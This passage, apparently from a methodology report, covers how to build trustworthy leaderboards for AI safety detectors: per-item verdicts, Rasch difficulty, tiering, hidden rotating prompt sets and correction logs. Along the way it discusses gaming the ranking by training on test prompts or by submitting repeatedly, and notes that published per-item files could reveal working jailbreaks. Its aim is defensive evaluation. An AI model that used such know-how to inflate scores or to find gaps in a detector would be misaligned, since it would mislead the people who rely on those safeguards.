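Testing whether one detector is better than another, or sorting detectors into tiers, requires every detector's verdict on every prompt, so a complete record for each row isn't enough. Hu publishes these verdicts for all 13 detectors in Safety-Flag, along with each detector's confidence in them. With about 1,400 prompts per detector, the release has fewer than 20,000 verdicts, so storing it costs almost nothing. Hu also publishes the list of prompt IDs, the label mapping and the code, and keeps a permanent archived copy. A later tester can add a detector and compare it with the others without running them again.

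The release contains no prompt texts. The seven source datasets have different licences. BeaverTails, for example, doesn't allow commercial use, and WildGuard's publisher makes users apply for access. A tester has to download the prompts from the original sources and match them by ID, which works only if those sources don't change their IDs or texts.

Per-item results also show which prompts are useful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, an entry in the lab's measurement database, has the results of 81 language models on all 450 XSTest prompts, 36,450 in total. The lab took them from HELM Safety, another Stanford leaderboard, and fitted a Rasch model. This statistical model gives each language model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty z, and calculates the probability of a correct result as:

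p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

Under the Rasch model, a language model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of being right on a prompt of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The lab fitted the abilities and difficulties to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. Given one correct and one incorrect result from that 20%, the Rasch model predicted a higher chance of success for the correct one about 90% of the time.

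A maintainer could use the difficulties to find prompts that every entrant gets right, which take as much computing to run as any others but don't help to separate the entrants. The database marks XSTest as saturated, which suggests that it has many such prompts. XSTest's entrants are language models that answer or refuse, but the same format would suit detectors if safe and unsafe prompts had separate calculations. A detector with a very low threshold gets most unsafe prompts right and many safe ones wrong, and a single ability score can't represent that pattern.

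Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) take a related approach, estimating the difficulty of test items and the uncertainty of scores together. Their employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied it to 22 language models and three tests. NIST reports that in many cases the approach measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Neither method can be used with total scores alone.

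### Rules for the whole table

The table should group detectors that the data can't separate into one tier and list them alphabetically, since many readers will assume the top row is the winner. Xu and colleagues, who proposed such tiers, also offer a rule that a suite needs about (δ/ε)² prompts to keep the expected inflation of the winning score below ε, where δ depends on how many close rivals there are and how often they disagree. For 20 equally accurate detectors that disagree on 10% of prompts, δ is about 0.42, so keeping the inflation under one percentage point takes about 1,750 prompts, and keeping it under half a point takes about 7,000.

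Leaderboards should report results for jailbreaks, prompt injections and plain harmful requests in separate columns, because a detector's rank on one suite is often a poor guide to its rank on another. A maintainer who wants an overall score can publish the weights and let readers change them.

Test prompts should be hidden and regularly replaced. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025), which ranks language models, draws a new subset of its safety datasets every quarter and releases all the test prompts from the previous round. Outsiders can then check old results, while entrants don't know which prompts will come next. But Li and colleagues created only ten of the 57 datasets, so most of the prompts were probably public already, and a developer could train on all of them. To protect against this, at least some of the prompts in each round have to be new.

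Replacing the prompts also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. A detector that scores 88% in autumn may be better than one that scored 90% in summer if the autumn prompts are harder. The maintainer therefore has to rerun at least a few of the existing detectors on every new set.

**Limits on submissions.** If each team is limited to four scored submissions per round, the coin-toss attack gains only about four points on 256 prompts. The table can also show how many submissions each team has made. Publishing a new score only when it is a clear improvement, as the Ladder does, further reduces how much teams can learn about the test set from their scores.

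A leaderboard should keep a log of corrections and withdrawals. For each correction, the log should give the old and new figures, the date and the reason. If someone finds that one of the six safe prompts flagged by the invented detector is unsafe, the detection rate becomes 116 of 129, or 89.9%, and the false positive rate falls from 4.7% to 5 of 127, or 3.9%. With per-item results, the maintainer can recalculate every row in seconds without running any detector again. Withdrawn entries should also stay in the log, so that a company can't enter five versions of a detector and hide the four that did worst.

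Version numbers make such changes easier to follow. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends a three-part number in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The first part changes when the test's design changes significantly, the second when testers add or adjust something, and the third when they fix an error.

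### What platforms and official bodies require

In early 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, launched a system for collecting test results (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). A dataset's owner registers it as a benchmark with a configuration file, and the dataset's page then gathers scores from the pages of individual models. Anyone can propose a score for any model. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires each entry to have a dataset, a task and a value, but the dataset revision, date, source and notes on the setup are optional. A valid entry can therefore contain little more than the one-line row for ExampleGuard. However, the platform keeps the files under version control, which automatically provides much of the log of corrections.

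Hugging Face's "verified" badge means that the test ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect, a standard program for running tests, so it is evidence that the run took place. EvalEval, the research coalition behind *Evaluation Cards*, also has a "verified" mark, but gives it to results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. This mark shows only who submitted the result, so a developer's self-reported score can have one, and neither label rules out contamination.

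A maintainer can use an existing file format for the fuller record. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents one with space for who ran the test, which model they tested, the settings, how the metric was calculated and, where available, the output on each item.

Official guidance is voluntary and more general. NIST published a draft guide to automated tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Under the draft, testers should write down what they want to measure, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test (Smith 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*). The International Network built on the draft in a July 2026 document, which recommends recording the model version, the provider, the commit hash of the code, the prompt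 template and the scoring settings, and keeping complete logs. These items cover the model, threshold and adapter fields in the minimum record.

Neither document is written for tables of detectors, and the International Network explicitly excludes safeguard testing. One of its rules of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keep 20–30% for the final score, though the Network adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. This split would suit a small suite badly. A quarter of 256 prompts is 64, or 32 per class, and a detector that caught 29 of 32 unsafe prompts would have an interval of 76% to 97%. The maintainer of a small table would do better to set thresholds on a different dataset and use all 256 prompts for scoring.

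NIST has also begun to run hidden tests itself, through a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it describes in a road map dated 24 July (NIST, 2026). Data owners contribute unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models and publishes the results. A row in NIST's *AITE Test Results* has the model's ID, the submission date, the version of the test set and a score with a 95% interval. In an example row for recognising emergencies in video, the score is 0.0688 and the interval runs from 0.0309 to 0.104, so readers can see that the later decimals mean nothing. However, the score combines false alarms and misses, so a product team can't separate the two.

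AITE's first three tests concern quantum devices, genome data and video, so it does not yet rank detectors. The maintainer of a detector table could in principle act as a data owner and offer a hidden suite, although NIST will accept very few new tests in the first phase. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on the current small number of datasets shouldn't be expected to hold for new data and tasks.

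The table below compares the four systems with part of the minimum record.

| Field | *Benchmarks & Model Cards* | Hu | Hugging Face | NIST's AITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the test set | yes | fixed list of prompt IDs | optional | yes |
| Both error rates | no, one value per record | yes | no, one value per record | combined in one score |
| 95% interval | no | yes | no | yes |
| Contamination | marked | overlap with training data reported separately | no field | hidden data reduce the risk |
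| Origin of the number | yes | Hu's own runs | optional | NIST's own runs |

### Where the standards conflict

Keeping the test prompts hidden makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. The maintainer can reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the prompt file at the start of each round and releasing the prompts when the round ends. Anyone can then use the hash to confirm that the released prompts are the original ones.

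Another option is to divide new prompts at random into a public half and a hidden half. Suppose a detector catches 122 of 128 unsafe prompts in the public half and 108 of 128 in the hidden half. A gap this large, 11 points, would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If the other detectors each do equally well on both halves, contamination or tuning on the public prompts is the likely explanation.

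Hosted detectors are harder to test with hidden prompts, because the maintainer has to send the prompts to the company's servers, where the company can keep them. A rival whose detector runs on the maintainer's own computer never receives them. NIST avoids the problem by having developers submit their models, and it protects both models and data as controlled information. A volunteer is unlikely to persuade a large company to hand over its model. It is safest to assume that a hidden set is no longer secret once a hosted detector has run on it.

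Publishing the prompts lets anyone check the labels, but it also lets developers train on them. Hu leaves out the prompt text, which respects the licences but doesn't prevent training, since the prompts are available elsewhere. Hu acknowledges that the results could help an attacker find a detector that misses a particular kind of harm, but replies that the models and datasets were already public.

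That reply is less convincing for newly written jailbreaks, because a per-item file with the full text would list working attacks on each product. The maintainer can publish the verdicts with item IDs and attack types immediately, then release the text at the end of the round, after the developers have had time to respond. For especially dangerous prompts, it is safer to share the text only with people who apply for access, though fewer people could then repeat the test.

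Hu found that the order of the models by F1 hardly changed when each dataset had about 100 prompts instead of 200. This is encouraging for volunteers with small budgets, but Hu drew the smaller samples from the same 200 prompts, so they were bound to resemble the full set. The five ranked models were also far apart, with F1 scores from 0.44 to 0.82 and at least three points between adjacent models, which made their order easier to preserve. Ranking two detectors that differ by one point would require a far larger test.

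Labelling usually costs more than computing. If two people spend a minute each on every prompt, 256 prompts take about eight and a half hours of work in total, and 4,000 take 133. A small guard model such as HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which takes a median of 14 milliseconds per prompt, can process 4,000 in about a minute. Large or hosted models are slower and can be expensive, but a maintainer who keeps the per-item results pays for each run only once.

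### An order of priority for a small budget

The International Network says it is an open question which practices a tester with few resources should put first. The order below is a judgement based on cost and on how much each step helps readers, and no study has tested it.

1. Fill in the minimum record for every row, including who ran the test and who paid. This takes minutes and prevents many of the worst misreadings.
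2. Publish the per-item results, with IDs in place of text where necessary. If the maintainer has no time for statistics, other people can then calculate intervals and compare detectors.
3. Put the detectors in tiers, show each suite separately and keep a log of changes. One script and a version-controlled repository are enough.
4. Add safe prompts until there are about 370, enough for a result with no false alarms to support a claim of 1% or less.
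5. Write a small hidden set, limit submissions to it and replace it once a year.
6. Enlarge every suite to thousands of prompts and pay an outside group to repeat the tests.

Ranking the hidden set fifth is the most debatable choice in this order. Contamination and tuning can distort a score more than sampling error does, and good records don't remove the distortion. But a hidden set takes days of writing and labelling every year, and outsiders can't check the results until the maintainer releases the prompts. For a table with a handful of entrants, the steps that take less work probably do more good. If vendors start quoting the table in their advertising, or if submissions become frequent, the hidden set should come before the extra safe prompts.
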